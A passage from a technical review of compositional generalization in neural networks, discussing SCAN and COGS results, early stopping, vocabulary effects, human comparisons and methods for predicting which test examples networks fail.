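A defender of the missing-rule hypothesis can account for the discordant pairs of 2019 in the same way. If a network translates "jump left after walk" but not "jump left after run", perhaps it has a rule for "jump left" that applies only when "after walk" follows. The defender can narrow the rule again for each further exception, until there is one rule per sentence. Such a set of rules is the dictionary of whole sentences that formally satisfies the principle of compositionality. With no limit on the number of rules, the hypothesis fits all 2⁷⁷⁰⁶ possible patterns of right and wrong answers on the jump test set, so no result could count against it.

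One remedy is to compare the length of the explanation with the length of what it explains. (The figures for SCAN here are original calculations.) Naming one missing rule among SCAN's eight modifiers, directions and conjunctions takes three yes-or-no choices. Listing which 2,400 of the 7,706 jump commands fail takes nearly 6,900 such choices if the failures have no pattern. If specifying a set of rules takes almost as many choices as listing the failures, the rules explain little. By contrast, Wei's two causes cover 5,539 failures.

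A narrow rule should also predict errors other than those used to formulate it. Bruns wrote a program of 19 sentence patterns, using only operations that a transformer can perform, and found that it also needed a rule to ignore nouns inside prepositional phrases when looking for the subject or object. Without that rule, a program would treat "table" as the subject of "The cake on the table burned". From the mistakes this would cause, Bruns correctly predicted the exact wrong answer for 96 per cent of a particular class of errors in a trained transformer, which is a much stricter test than predicting only that the answer would be wrong.

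The same can be done for the 2019 pair. SCAN has 21 phrases that contain "walk" and could follow "jump left after", such as "walk twice" and "walk around right", and each has a counterpart with "run". The rule came from one pair, which leaves 20 to test it. If the network can jump left only after "walk", it should succeed on all 20 "walk" commands and fail on all 20 "run" commands. If its errors are independent and occur at the overall rate of 30.8 per cent, only about four of the 20 pairs should show this pattern.

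Retraining with new random seeds also helps test whether a network learned a narrow rule from the data. The structural gaps in *COGS* recur from seed to seed because the training data leave out the same structures every time. A rule that works only after "walk" should not recur like this, because the symmetry between "walk" and "run" makes a rule that works only after "run" equally likely. Even if such a rule correctly described one trained network, the network would not have learned it from the data.

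## The view that the test or the output process hides what was learned

Hupkes and colleagues took the 2019 convolutional network's unsystematic errors to mean that it had not fully mastered any of the rules. This assumes that a mastered rule always shows in the output, which may not be true. People make mistakes with rules they know. A network could translate a command correctly and then stop too early, or the training set could make it needlessly hard to apply a rule to a new word.

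### Stopping too early

A decoder has to produce the right actions and stop at the right point. It stops by producing an end symbol, which competes with the actions at every step.

Lake and Baroni made two checks for such problems on the length split, which tests longer outputs than those in training. One tested whether the decoder had caused the errors, since it picked the most probable action at each step without looking ahead and could miss a sequence that was more probable overall. In that case, the network would have given the correct sequence a higher probability than its own output. This happened for fewer than one test command per run, so the decoder's search caused almost none of the errors. The errors on the jump split were not search failures either.

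Next, they supplied the correct length. Whenever the network tried to stop early, they ignored the end symbol and took the second most probable choice. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, made a similar check and also trained networks without any end symbol. The table gives percentage accuracy on the length split over five runs. The results from Lake and Baroni are means, and the others are medians.

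| Network | Normal scoring | Correct length supplied | Trained without end symbol, length supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (Lake and Baroni) | 13.8 | 23.6 | not tested |
| GRU with attention (Lake and Baroni) | 20.8 | 60.2 | not tested |
| LSTM (Newman and colleagues) | 16 | 18 | 61 |
| Transformer (Newman and colleagues) | 0 | 53 | 58 |

The transformer is the clearest case of hidden ability, because the same trained network went from 0 to 53 per cent once it could no longer stop early. Supplying the length barely helped the LSTM of Newman and colleagues, but training it without an end symbol raised its accuracy to 61 per cent. Learning when to stop had evidently changed what the network learned about the actions. When the LSTM was trained with an end symbol, its internal states stayed in one region once that symbol became the most probable choice. If forced to continue, it tended to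 repeat its last action or add unrelated ones, such as jumps in response to a command that called only for walking and turning.

As well as new lengths, this test set contains new phrases such as "walk around left thrice", which never occur in training because they need 24 actions by themselves. Newman and colleagues point out that about 80 per cent of the test commands contain such a phrase. The exact number is 3,144 of 3,920, by an original count from the SCAN grammar. The other 776 commands all have eight or nine words, and none needs exactly 26 actions.

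These counts help to explain why Lake and Baroni's LSTM succeeded only on commands of eight or nine words, and why its accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions. A network that correctly translated all the commands of 24 or 25 actions that lack such a phrase, and no others, would score 14.9 per cent. The LSTM scored 13.8 per cent. Much of its trouble with long outputs therefore seems to come from a missing phrase pattern, similar to the templates of Loula and colleagues.

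The GRU had learned more than its normal score suggested. To reach 60.2 per cent, it must have correctly translated at least half of the commands containing the new phrases, even though "around" and "thrice" had occurred together in training only with "turn". But its accuracy fell from 95.76 per cent on commands of 24 actions to 22.8 per cent on commands of 48. Every command of 48 actions consists of two of the new phrases, so the fall reflects unfamiliar phrases as well as length.

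Early stopping could also account for both failures that Dessì and Baroni published. The output for "walk around right" ended too soon, and the output for "jump left after run" lacked its last action, a jump. However, the same network stopped at the right time for "jump left after walk", which requires the same number of actions. Early stopping would explain where the error occurred but not why it depended on the verb. It also can't explain outputs that had the right length but contained a wrong action, which were common when the decoder was wide.

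### Too few verbs

Like Loula and colleagues, Bastings and colleagues objected to the jump split because nothing in the training data shows that "jump" is a verb. When they added one longer command with "jump" to the training set, the accuracy of their GRU with attention rose from 12.5 to 58.2 per cent. It reached 88.0 per cent with eight such commands and 99.6 per cent with 32.

Lake and Baroni had needed more examples for smaller gains, but they always trained for 100,000 steps, while Bastings and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on held-back commands was best. The training procedure may have mattered in translation too. In the English–French test with the invented word "daxy", Bastings and colleagues' GRU got 70.8 per cent of the new sentences right, compared with one in eight for Lake and Baroni's network.

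Bastings and colleagues did not conclude that their networks had learned to compose. Because a network can translate SCAN almost phrase by phrase, they also tested the reverse task, NACS, in which the network receives a sequence of actions and has to produce a command for it. Any command that translates back into the input counts as correct.

NACS, the reverse of SCAN, requires a network to keep track of its own output. Four left turns can come from "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", so whether "twice" should follow depends on the words already written. Likewise, the same actions can come from "walk and run" or "run after walk", and the right conjunction depends on which verb came first. On the random split, a GRU with no access to its previous output scored 100 per cent on SCAN but 51.2 on NACS. With 32 added "jump" commands, the full GRU scored 99.6 per cent on SCAN and 42.0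 on NACS. A high score on SCAN is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned general rules, but NACS also requires other abilities, so a low score on it doesn't show that the network failed to learn the rules of SCAN.

Patel and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, kept "jump" as a one-word command in the training set and added other verbs. Each new verb was an arbitrary word with its own action and followed the same grammar as "walk". The training set grew no larger, and the test set did not change. With enough verbs, both transformers and LSTMs became nearly perfect on "jump", and the vector for "jump" moved closer to the vectors of the other verbs.

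The added verbs helped only if they were used often enough in training. When most of them occurred in just one longer command, the networks still struggled. But a transformer trained on only 2,000 examples did well when many verbs were used often.

Another of their experiments tests more directly whether a network can have a rule and fail to show it. They trained a transformer on 50 verbs, then continued training on the original SCAN data, in which three verbs appear in combination with other words and "jump" appears only on its own. The network generalized very poorly when all its weights could change, but almost perfectly when only the word vectors and the output layer could. The frozen part already contained operations that worked for any verb, so the network only had to learn to treat "jump" as one. Training all the weights on the small vocabulary evidently damaged these operations or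 left the network unable to apply them to "jump".

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, extended the argument from words to structures. By type diversity they mean the number of ways to build an item of a given type. "Walk" and "run" are two ways to build a verb, while "a cat" and "a cat on a mat" are two ways to build a noun phrase. They trained small transformers on 120 variants of SCAN, with 14 seeds for each. Accuracy on "jump" rose from near zero to 93 per cent when they added 90 verbs. It rose to only 76 per cent when they also added 90 new verb-phrase patterns, because the training sets were of similar size and so each verb had fewer examples. Accuracy on a withheld phrase pattern rose similarly as they added other patterns.

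They also returned to prepositional phrases attached to subjects, a gap in *COGS* on which transformers had scored zero. In their version of the task, accuracy started at 1.7 per cent. It rose to 55.4 per cent when the training data also included noun phrases with adjectives, relative clauses and participles, as in "a dog eating a bone". It reached 92.4 per cent after they added plurals, verb tenses and two invented kinds of noun phrase. As expected, the tenses alone made little difference, because they do not create new noun phrases. Adding 60 per cent more sentences of the old kinds did not help.

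Researchers disagree about whether the original test was fair. According to Moisio and colleagues, Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a fair training set must show every operation applied to every kind of structure that appears in the test. By this standard, a fair test could put a new noun in the subject position, but not a new kind of noun phrase. Moisio and colleagues agree that meeting this condition is sufficient for fairness, but they don't think it is necessary. They think it is reasonable to expect a network to understand a sentence whose subject has a structure it has never seen, because human readers can.

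Lake and Baroni likewise held that the training data of the jump split are enough to learn the general rule for "twice". The results with larger vocabularies show that standard networks can learn something close to this rule, but not that a network trained on the original SCAN data had learned it. In most of these experiments, the richer data changed what the network learned. Only the experiment with frozen weights distinguishes whether a network has a general operation from whether it applies that operation to "jump".

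### Scattered errors and small vocabularies

Scattered errors may come from small vocabularies and would then disappear in networks trained on richer data. A network that has seen only three other verbs in use may place "jump" near the border between success and failure. Small accidental differences between "walk" and "run" could then decide whether the network handles a command with "jump" correctly. With more verbs, "jump" would move away from the border and these differences would no longer matter.

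Networks trained on more verbs varied less between seeds, which fits this idea. In Moisio and colleagues' experiments on *COGS*, the standard deviation was 18.2 points when mean accuracy was 55.4 per cent, and 1.9 points when it was 92.4 per cent. But accuracies near 100 per cent have little room to vary, so this is weak support.

One of Patel and colleagues' experiments allowed a better test. They trained transformers with 100 fully used verbs and ten verbs that appeared only alone, then tested every "jump" command in ten versions, one for each of those ten verbs. The best network got 94.5 per cent of the 77,060 versions right. If its errors came from missing phrase patterns, all ten versions of a command would fail together, and about 5.5 per cent of the 7,706 commands would fail. If the errors were independent, about 43 per cent of the commands would fail in at least one version. (These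 predictions are original calculations.) Patel and colleagues reported only the overall accuracy, so the errors could have been of either kind.

Vocabulary size cannot be the whole explanation. SCAN has only two directions, so on the around-right split "left" is the only other direction a network can generalize from. Yet Chaabouni and colleagues' transformer, with the same small vocabulary, did far better on this split than the convolutional network.

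### Errors that people make

People who argue about systematicity usually assume that humans would generalize perfectly. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, tested this assumption with a small language of invented words. The correct response to each instruction was a row of coloured circles. Four words stood for single colours and three worked as functions. One function repeated a colour three times, another alternated two colours, and the third joined two parts in reverse order. The researchers assigned words to colours and functions at random for each participant.

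Thirty people learned the language from 14 examples, starting with two for each function before moving on to combinations. One colour word appeared only alone during study but occurred in every test instruction, much like "jump" in the jump split. People responded correctly to 84.3 per cent of the new instructions with a single function and 76.0 per cent of those that combined functions. Recurrent networks trained on the same 14 examples never scored above 2.5 per cent.

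This weakens the argument that one isolated example is too little evidence, although the people had a lifetime of experience with language and the networks did not. The human scores also depended on favourable conditions. In *Compositional generalization in artificial neural networks and humans*, a talk about this research, Baroni noted that people needed to keep the examples in view and learn step by step, and were "not perfect composers either". The reported scores exclude both participants who missed two or more attention checks and any stage in which a participant failed the study phase. Without any exclusions, overall accuracy was 72.0 per cent.

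Participants' errors showed two biases. In 24.4 per cent of the errors, they gave exactly one circle for each word, as if a function word were another colour. The other bias involved the function that reverses order. For example, if "dax" is red, "lug" is blue and "kiki" reverses the order, "dax kiki lug" should give blue, then red. In 23.3 per cent of the errors on instructions with this function, participants kept the parts in the order of the input and answered red, then blue.

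Lake and colleagues then tested these biases with new participants. When the examples did not show how to join words, 93.9 per cent of responses kept the input order. In another experiment, 29 people guessed the meanings of invented phrases without seeing any examples, and 17 of them matched each word to one colour of its own and kept the order. The biases are therefore general expectations about language-like tasks. They help people learn most words quickly but mislead them about functions that break the pattern.

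A biased error comes from applying a wrong rule consistently, so a researcher can predict the wrong answer regardless of the particular words. Someone who ignores the reversal in "dax kiki lug" should also ignore it when another colour word replaces "lug", and the minimal pair would not be discordant. With a scattered error, replacing the word can change whether the answer is correct, and knowing one failure does not help to predict the next.

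Networks also make biased errors. The transformer that Jiang and colleagues examined usually left out JUMP and repeated an output from training. Some human errors may be scattered, since three-quarters of the errors people made did not follow the one-circle-per-word pattern and Lake and colleagues did not compare minimal pairs. Meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), which *Compositional-ARC* (2025) describes as a way to model human-like generalization, later used human responses to train networks.

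### Competence and performance

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers often compare people and machines unfairly. Firestone uses a distinction Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim". Someone who knows how nested clauses work can still find a sentence with several of them hard to follow, because memory is limited.

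Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a related bias, "anthropofabulation", which means scoring other minds and machines against an inflated idea of human ability. The expectation of perfect generalization on SCAN is open to this criticism. People scored 76 per cent on combined functions in a much smaller language, so an accuracy of 69.2 per cent on the jump split does not by itself show that a network has no rules. The tasks differ too much to rank the two learners by these scores.

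Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer, and illustrates each with research on image recognition.

- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture can fool a network while people notice nothing. When researchers placed a model of the human retina in front of the network, the changes needed to fool it also misled people who saw the picture briefly.
- Give people the machine's limits. Some networks label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People who had to choose from the network's own labels agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
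- Adapt the task to each. People recognize an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but they showed the same collapse when researchers used patches selected for networks.

Some differences between people and networks remain even when the comparison is fair. Nine image networks learned to judge whether one shape was inside another but stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such same-or-different problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not clearly above chance after a million. Firestone found no difference in eyesight, answer choices or task design that could explain this, and concluded that these networks probably lacked the ability to judge sameness.

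By this standard, supplying the correct output length on SCAN is a good test, because it removes one obstacle and shows whether the rest of the translation was right. The comparison with people in Lake and colleagues' experiment is less balanced. People could look at the examples while answering, whereas the networks had to store them in their weights. However, the networks received 10,000 training presentations.

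Inattention is a common performance problem in people, and Lake and colleagues used attention checks to screen it out. It cannot explain the errors of a trained network that always picks the most probable action and has no random element. If such a network fails on "jump left after run" once, it will fail every time, whereas a person who slips may well answer correctly a minute later.

A deterministic network can still have lasting limits, for example on memory or output length. But a general limit of this kind would affect "jump left after walk" and "jump left after run" equally, because they have the same number of words and actions. A limit that affects only "walk" or only "run" is hard to distinguish from what the network has learned about that verb.

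The errors could still be slips if the accidental differences between training runs act like noise that training has fixed in place. Running the same network again will not remove this noise, but combining many networks trained with different seeds might.

If each jump command failed in a random 30.8 per cent of networks, matching the overall error rate reported in 2019, a majority vote among 15 networks would be right about 94 per cent of the time, by this report's own calculation. If the same 30.8 per cent of commands failed in every network, the vote would be right 69.2 per cent of the time, no better than a single network. A large gain from voting would suggest that the training procedure tends towards the correct rules and that the errors arise by chance in individual runs. Each network would still make its own errors every time, so the group would be competent, but not necessarily any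 one network in it.

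## Whether anything predicts which examples fail

Errors that are spread evenly over words and rules can still follow a pattern that is not in the grammar. Some combinations may be hard for every network because of gaps in the training data, while others may be hard for only one network because of the weights it happened to learn. In both cases it should be possible to predict which examples will fail, and several research groups have tried.

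### Failures that networks share

Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, studied semantic parsing, which translates sentences into executable programs. In each of their splits, no test program appeared in the training data. They fine-tuned four pretrained transformers (two sizes each of T5 and BART) on every split and counted how often all four were right or all four were wrong on the same example. The last column gives the agreement rate expected if each network failed on a random subset of the examples. All figures are percentages.

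| Dataset | Accuracy of the four networks | All four agree | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVR | 85–88 | 82.5 | 57.1 |
| Overnight, machine-made sentences | 59–62 | 86.8 | 15.8 |
| Overnight, rephrased by people | 24–28 | 76.9 | 29.3 |
| Schema2QA | 78–88 | 75.3 | 47.0 |
| ATIS | 76–79 | 85.6 | 36.7 |

The four networks agreed far more often than chance predicts, so much of the difficulty must come from the examples and the training data. But they disagreed on 13 to 25 per cent of the examples, and scattered errors like those of 2019 would be among these. Bogin and colleagues left out the 4 to 7 per cent of examples on which the networks split two against two, so their later predictions mostly concern shared failures.

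Networks that differ only in their seed also share many errors. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They kept its pretrained weights and varied only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On 9,815 ordinary test examples, accuracy stayed between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. All 100 networks were right on 6,526 examples and all 100 were wrong on 526. If each network had erred independently on 16 per cent of examples, all 100 would have agreed on practically none. Each network made about 1,570 errors, a third of which were shared by all 100. Some of the 526 examples had doubtful labels and others required counting or knowledge of the world, but McCoy and colleagues could find no reason for some of the failures.

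### New combinations of neighbouring symbols

Bogin and colleagues proposed that an example is hard if its program contains an unobserved local structure. They draw each program as a tree, with every function above its arguments, and also link neighbouring arguments of the same function. A local structure is a connected piece of this graph with two to four symbols. It is unobserved if it never occurs in the training programs.

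They add that a new structure is easier if training contained a similar one. Two structures can count as similar only if they have the same shape and differ in at most one symbol. How similar they are then depends on how far the two exchanged symbols have had the same neighbours in training. The score for a whole program p is

easiness(p) = min over s in p of [ max over t in training of sim(s, t) ],

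so each structure s gets the score of its best match t, and the program gets the score of its worst structure.

For example, "either most cats are gray or there is a black cat" has a program of the form or(most(…), exists(filter(black, find(cat)))). Suppose that training included every pair of linked symbols in it except "exists" directly above "filter". (The example uses an illustration by Bogin and colleagues for the similarity of "exists" and "most", and ignores links between neighbouring arguments when comparing symbols.)

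1. Training contains two pairs that differ from the new one in a single symbol: "most" above "filter", and "exists" above "find".
2. "Exists" and "most" have both occurred under "and" and "or", an overlap of 1. "Exists" has had only "find" below it, while "most" has had "find" and "filter", an overlap of ½. Their similarity is the average, 0.75.
3. "Filter" and "find" take different arguments, so their similarity is lower, say 0.2. The best match for the new pair is therefore 0.75.
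4. All other pairs were observed and score 1, so the easiness of the program is 0.75. Without "most" above "filter" in training, it would be 0.2.

Bogin and colleagues tested the rule by comparing its scores with the majority result of the four networks. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance, in per cent, that a randomly chosen success has a higher easiness score than a randomly chosen failure. A useless rule gets 50. The first column uses structures of up to three symbols.

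| Dataset | Local structures | Adjacent symbols in the written program | Program length | Local structures, LSTM decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVR | 93.1 | 88.5 | 49.7 | 81.6 |
| Overnight, machine-made | 91.0 | 58.2 | 45.9 | 84.2 |
| Overnight, rephrased | 74.8 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 71.0 |
| Schema2QA | 81.6 | 69.7 | 43.4 | 60.7 |
| ATIS | 78.7 | 69.9 | 47.4 | 76.9 |

The rule predicts failures well, while the length of an example does not help predict them. Using symbols that are adjacent in the written program gives worse predictions than using neighbours in the program's tree, even though the networks are trained on the written form. The rule is less accurate for sentences written by people, perhaps because it ignores the wording of the sentence and so misses errors caused by ambiguity.

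The errors also tend to occur at the new structure itself. In one COVR example, the program needed "exists" under "or", a pair absent from training. All four networks produced the first half of the program correctly, then each put a different wrong symbol where "exists" should have been. Among wrong COVR outputs for programs containing a pair absent from training, the first error was at the second symbol of such a pair 76.5 per cent of the time. The figure was 28 to 45 per cent on the other datasets.

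Bogin and colleagues then used the rule to build difficult splits of COVR. Mean accuracy was 19.7 per cent when they withheld a whole group of similar structures, 92.6 per cent when they withheld only half of each group, and 94.6 per cent on random splits by program pattern. So a new combination is hard mainly when nothing like it occurred in training. This fits the results on SCAN with larger vocabularies, where "jump" became easy once the network was trained on many other verbs.

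### Evidence that two pieces are interchangeable

For the three-symbol task of Chang and colleagues, the best predictor was the number of shared contexts showing that two opening pairs are interchangeable. They also worked out how much training data a network needs if it relies on such substitutions alone. With n symbols, and k shared contexts required for each substitution, the number of examples grows roughly as nᶜ, where

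c = 2.5 − 0.5/k.

For k = 2, this gives an exponent of 2.25, and the measured exponent was 2.26. The measured value hardly changed when the network grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so the limit seems to come from the data.

They could also predict which tasks would stay hard. In one variant, the second symbol affects the answer directly as well as through the hidden intermediate symbol. Two opening pairs are then interchangeable only if they also share their second symbol, which leaves much less evidence for each substitution. Under normal training, networks failed to master this variant even when given nearly every possible example. After extremely long training, one network reached 96 per cent accuracy, but its internal vectors still formed a separate cluster for each combination of hidden symbol and second symbol, rather than a single cluster for each hidden symbol.

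Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found a related predictor for networks that apply several functions in a row. The functions work on strings of letters, for example by sorting them or keeping only the vowels, and the networks are tested on new sequences of familiar functions. Networks that had to give the final answer directly did well mainly when training had included a different sequence with the same overall effect. Finding the most frequent letter and then sorting, for instance, gives the same result as sorting first, since a single letter is already sorted. Accuracy was 70 per cent when every test sequence had at least a partial equivalent in training and 4 per cent when none did.

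In another experiment, the functions were random letter substitutions, so no two sequences were equivalent. The direct networks got no new sequence right, even with only two functions, while networks trained to write out each intermediate result were almost perfect. However, the latter networks' accuracy fell when functions appeared in different positions at test time than in training. Pruthi and colleagues recommend calling a test item new only if its overall effect is new.

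SCAN also has equivalent commands, because "x and y" means the same as "y after x". About four-fifths of the test conjunctions in the random split therefore have an equivalent in training, but none do in the jump split, because both versions contain "jump".

### What the training data cannot explain

These predictors explain failures that many networks share, such as the scores of zero on prepositional phrases attached to subjects in *COGS*. They cannot explain why a network outputs the jump action after "walk" but not after "run". The jump training set is symmetric between the two verbs, so predictors based on local structures, shared contexts and equivalent commands have the same value for both commands in the pair.

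Apart from small imbalances in the sample drawn for one training run, only the trained network itself could explain the difference.

### Differences between equally trained networks

Seeds can make a large difference even when ordinary test scores are almost identical. McCoy and colleagues gave their 100 networks a second test, HANS, which contains sentences that share all their words but differ in structure. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", and a network that only compares words will get this wrong. When subject and object were swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, with a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 17. On sentences with prepositional phrases, it ranged from 4 to 76 per cent. Some structures were difficult for every network. None scored above 4 per cent on passives, such as "the senators were helped by the managers".

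Training may lead to many different solutions that fit the training data equally well, and small accidents may decide between them. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the same networks fall into two groups, one that uses sentence structure and one that mostly compares words, and that each group occupies its own region of low training loss.

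Other tasks show the same spread. McCoy and colleagues cite a study by Weber and colleagues in which 50 networks all scored above 99 per cent on ordinary test items but ranged from nearly zero to over 90 per cent on one set of new items. In another study, by Liška and colleagues, only a few of 5,000 recurrent networks learned to compose lookup tables. *Complexity Induction* (2026) reports 80 runs of an image classifier tested on combinations of colour and shape withheld from training. Every run with standard labels scored zero, while runs with modified labelling scored from below 10 to above 90 per cent.

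A bad run may be hard to recognise from its training. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), two of 24 runs failed to learn to compose. Their training loss was low, and they gave their own outputs higher probabilities than successful runs with the same amount of training data gave theirs.

One network can outscore another through luck with a particular test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this luck from differences in true accuracy, using 1,000 training runs each of a smaller and a larger BERT. The smaller network's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated spread in true accuracy was only 0.21. For the larger network, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation came from differences in true accuracy.

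The 2019 convolutional network resembles the larger BERT in this respect. If each of the 7,706 jump commands had failed independently with a probability of 30.8 per cent, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds would have been about 0.5 points, by this report's own calculation. It was actually 8.2 points. Some seeds must therefore have produced networks better at the whole task, or at large parts of it.

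These results don't show which commands a given network fails. A network that gets 40 per cent of the subject–object exchanges right might fail whenever a particular noun or verb appears, or its failures might follow no discernible pattern. McCoy and colleagues report only the total for each structure. Replacing "doctor" with "judge" in their sentences would give natural minimal pairs.

### Interference between feature directions

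In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to predict individual failures from a network's internal vectors. A vector of 64 numbers has room for only 64 mutually perpendicular directions. A network that needs to represent many more features can use directions that are not quite perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. If only a few features are active at once, an ideal decoder can still recover them exactly. Lu and colleagues suppose that real networks decode imperfectly, and that two features with similar directions therefore interfere with each other when they occur together.

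Their measure, compositional interference (CI), uses the cosine between two directions. For an input with n features whose directions are a₁ to aₙ,

CI = max over i of (1/n) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|.

For each feature, one adds up its overlap with all the others, then takes the largest of these sums and divides by n.

An example with invented numbers shows how the measure can separate the two commands of the 2019 pair. Suppose any two of the words "jump", "left", "after" and "walk" have a cosine of 0.1. Each word's cosines with the other three then sum to 0.3, so the CI of "jump left after walk" is 0.3/4 = 0.075. Suppose "run" has the same cosines as "walk", except that its cosine with "jump" is 0.5. In "jump left after run", the sum for "jump" is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.7, so the CI is 0.7/4 = 0.175. The command with "run" should therefore be more likely to fail. A researcher can calculate the CI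 from the vectors of the separate words, without running the model on the command.

Lu and colleagues tested this on SCAN using small transformers with vectors of 8, 12, 32 or 64 numbers. They trained the transformers on 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 80 per cent of the distinct commands, always with 100,000 training examples in total. For each word, they averaged the network's internal vectors over the training commands containing that word. They then ranked the test commands by CI and checked whether the failures came first.

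The table shows some of the results. Precision here is the share of failures among the top-ranked commands, averaged over all cut-offs. A random ranking would have a precision equal to the failure rate. The correlation is between CI and a correct answer, so it should be negative.

| Numbers per vector | Commands in training (%) | Failure rate (%) | Precision (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
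| 12 | 4 | 29.7 | 45.9 | −0.28 |
| 64 | 4 | 20.9 | 31.9 | −0.22 |
| 8 | 8 | 53.2 | 57.2 | −0.12 |
| 64 | 8 | 4.3 | 14.6 | −0.18 |
| 8 | 16 | 23.4 | 25.7 | −0.07 |
| 64 | 16 | 1.5 | 7.6 | −0.14 |
| 8 | 32 | 5.1 | 8.9 | −0.14 |

At 64 and 80 per cent coverage, only the smallest networks still failed often enough for a meaningful test, and the correlations were −0.18 and −0.08.

CI predicts failures better than chance in all of these cases, but only weakly. Even the strongest correlation, −0.28, accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation between right and wrong answers. The effect generally remained among commands with the same number of different words, so length alone does not explain it. It was weaker for the shortest commands, where many errors came from confusing two modifiers, for example by jumping three times for "jump twice". CI correlated more strongly with correctness than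 word frequency or co-occurrence did in 11 of 13 comparisons.

The cause is less clear. SCAN's 13 words cannot all have perpendicular directions in a vector of 8 or 12 numbers, but they could in one of 64. If crowding caused the errors, CI should matter less in the larger networks, yet its correlations there were about as strong. The larger networks may also be crowded, since they have to represent positions and actions as well as words. But similar directions could equally mean that the network has not learned to tell the words apart.

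Lu and colleagues trained networks of one size on identical data, changing only the seed, and kept the 75 with accuracy below 99 per cent. They predicted each network's failures 75 times, once from its own vectors and once from those of each of the others. If the data alone determined which commands fail, a network's own vectors would predict its failures no better than another network's. When the predictions were ranked from worst to best, the one from the network's own vectors came 42nd on average, compared with 38th expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small. A network's own vectors gave a better prediction than another network's about 55 per cent of the time, so most of what CI captures seems to be common to all the networks.

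### Questions with two steps and facts in other languages

Lu and colleagues also tested larger language models on questions such as "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?" They used only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately, so any failure had to come from combining them. Llama-3.2, with 3 billion parameters, still failed 78.4 per cent of the time. Ranking the questions by CI gave a precision of 87.3 per cent and a correlation of −0.21. The correlations for OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B were −0.15 and −0.21. When they grouped questions with similar CI and compared the groups' average accuracies, the correlation had a magnitude of around 0.9, but a correlation between averages is of little use for predicting the result on any single question.

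The result depends on an adjustment to the vectors. Questions about similar subjects have similar vectors, and some subjects are harder than others, so Lu and colleagues subtracted each subject group's average vector before measuring angles. Without this step, the correlation for Llama changed sign, to +0.18. The adjustment was reasonable, because CI predicted failures within individual groups even without it, but the sign change shows that raw angles are not a reliable guide to which examples fail.

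For facts in other languages, one study measured the overlap (CI) between the vector for a fact in English and a set of directions typical of the target language. In all ten languages, Llama-3.2 was more likely to fail when the overlap was large. The correlation was strongest for Dutch (−0.29) and weakest for Chinese (−0.08). In two other models, CI predicted failures better than a random ranking in 19 of 20 cases. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, which was trained on a lot of Chinese and may not go through English to recall a fact.

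### Whether the network's vectors combine regularly

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, ask instead whether a network's vectors combine in a regular way. In mathematics, a homomorphism is a map that preserves an operation, so that combining two things and then mapping them gives the same result as mapping them first and then combining. If Φ(e) is the network's vector for an expression e, there should be one operation ⋆ with

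Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂) ≈ Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂)

for all expressions e₁ and e₂ that can be combined. An and Du train a small function to act as ⋆ and call its average error the homomorphism error. A network that handled "walk twice" and "run twice" by unrelated means would have a large error, because no single operation for "twice" would fit both.

They trained small transformers on a language similar to SCAN and inserted up to 15 meaningless words into the training commands. As the number of these words rose, accuracy on longer new commands fell from about 47 to 42 per cent, and the homomorphism error for modifiers such as "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. A curve fitted to the averages for each noise level explained 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Adding a penalty for homomorphism error to the training objective improved accuracy (p = 0.023).

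The measure may not capture composition. In the penalty, An and Du define the vector for a phrase as the average of the vectors for its two words, and the function that has to predict it receives both word vectors. A linear function could therefore calculate the average exactly, whatever the network had learned. The penalty may have helped for some other reason, such as keeping the vectors small.

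Homomorphism error also describes a whole network, so it can predict which of two networks will do better but not which commands either will fail. A version calculated for each command could predict individual failures. If the vector for "jump left after run" were far from what ⋆ predicts and the vector for "jump left after walk" were close, that would at least locate the difference between the two commands in the network's representations.

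### The untested case of "walk" and "run"

Training leaves accidental differences between the vectors of equivalent words, which could explain why a network gets only one command of a walk–run pair right. There appears to be no published test of whether these differences predict which command fails. Lu and colleagues' drawing of two commands that differ only in "run" and "jump" illustrates a hypothesis, not a result. Their experiment with 75 networks comes closest to such a test, but it did not compare pairs, and the networks were trained on a random part of SCAN, so "walk" and "run" were only approximately equivalent.

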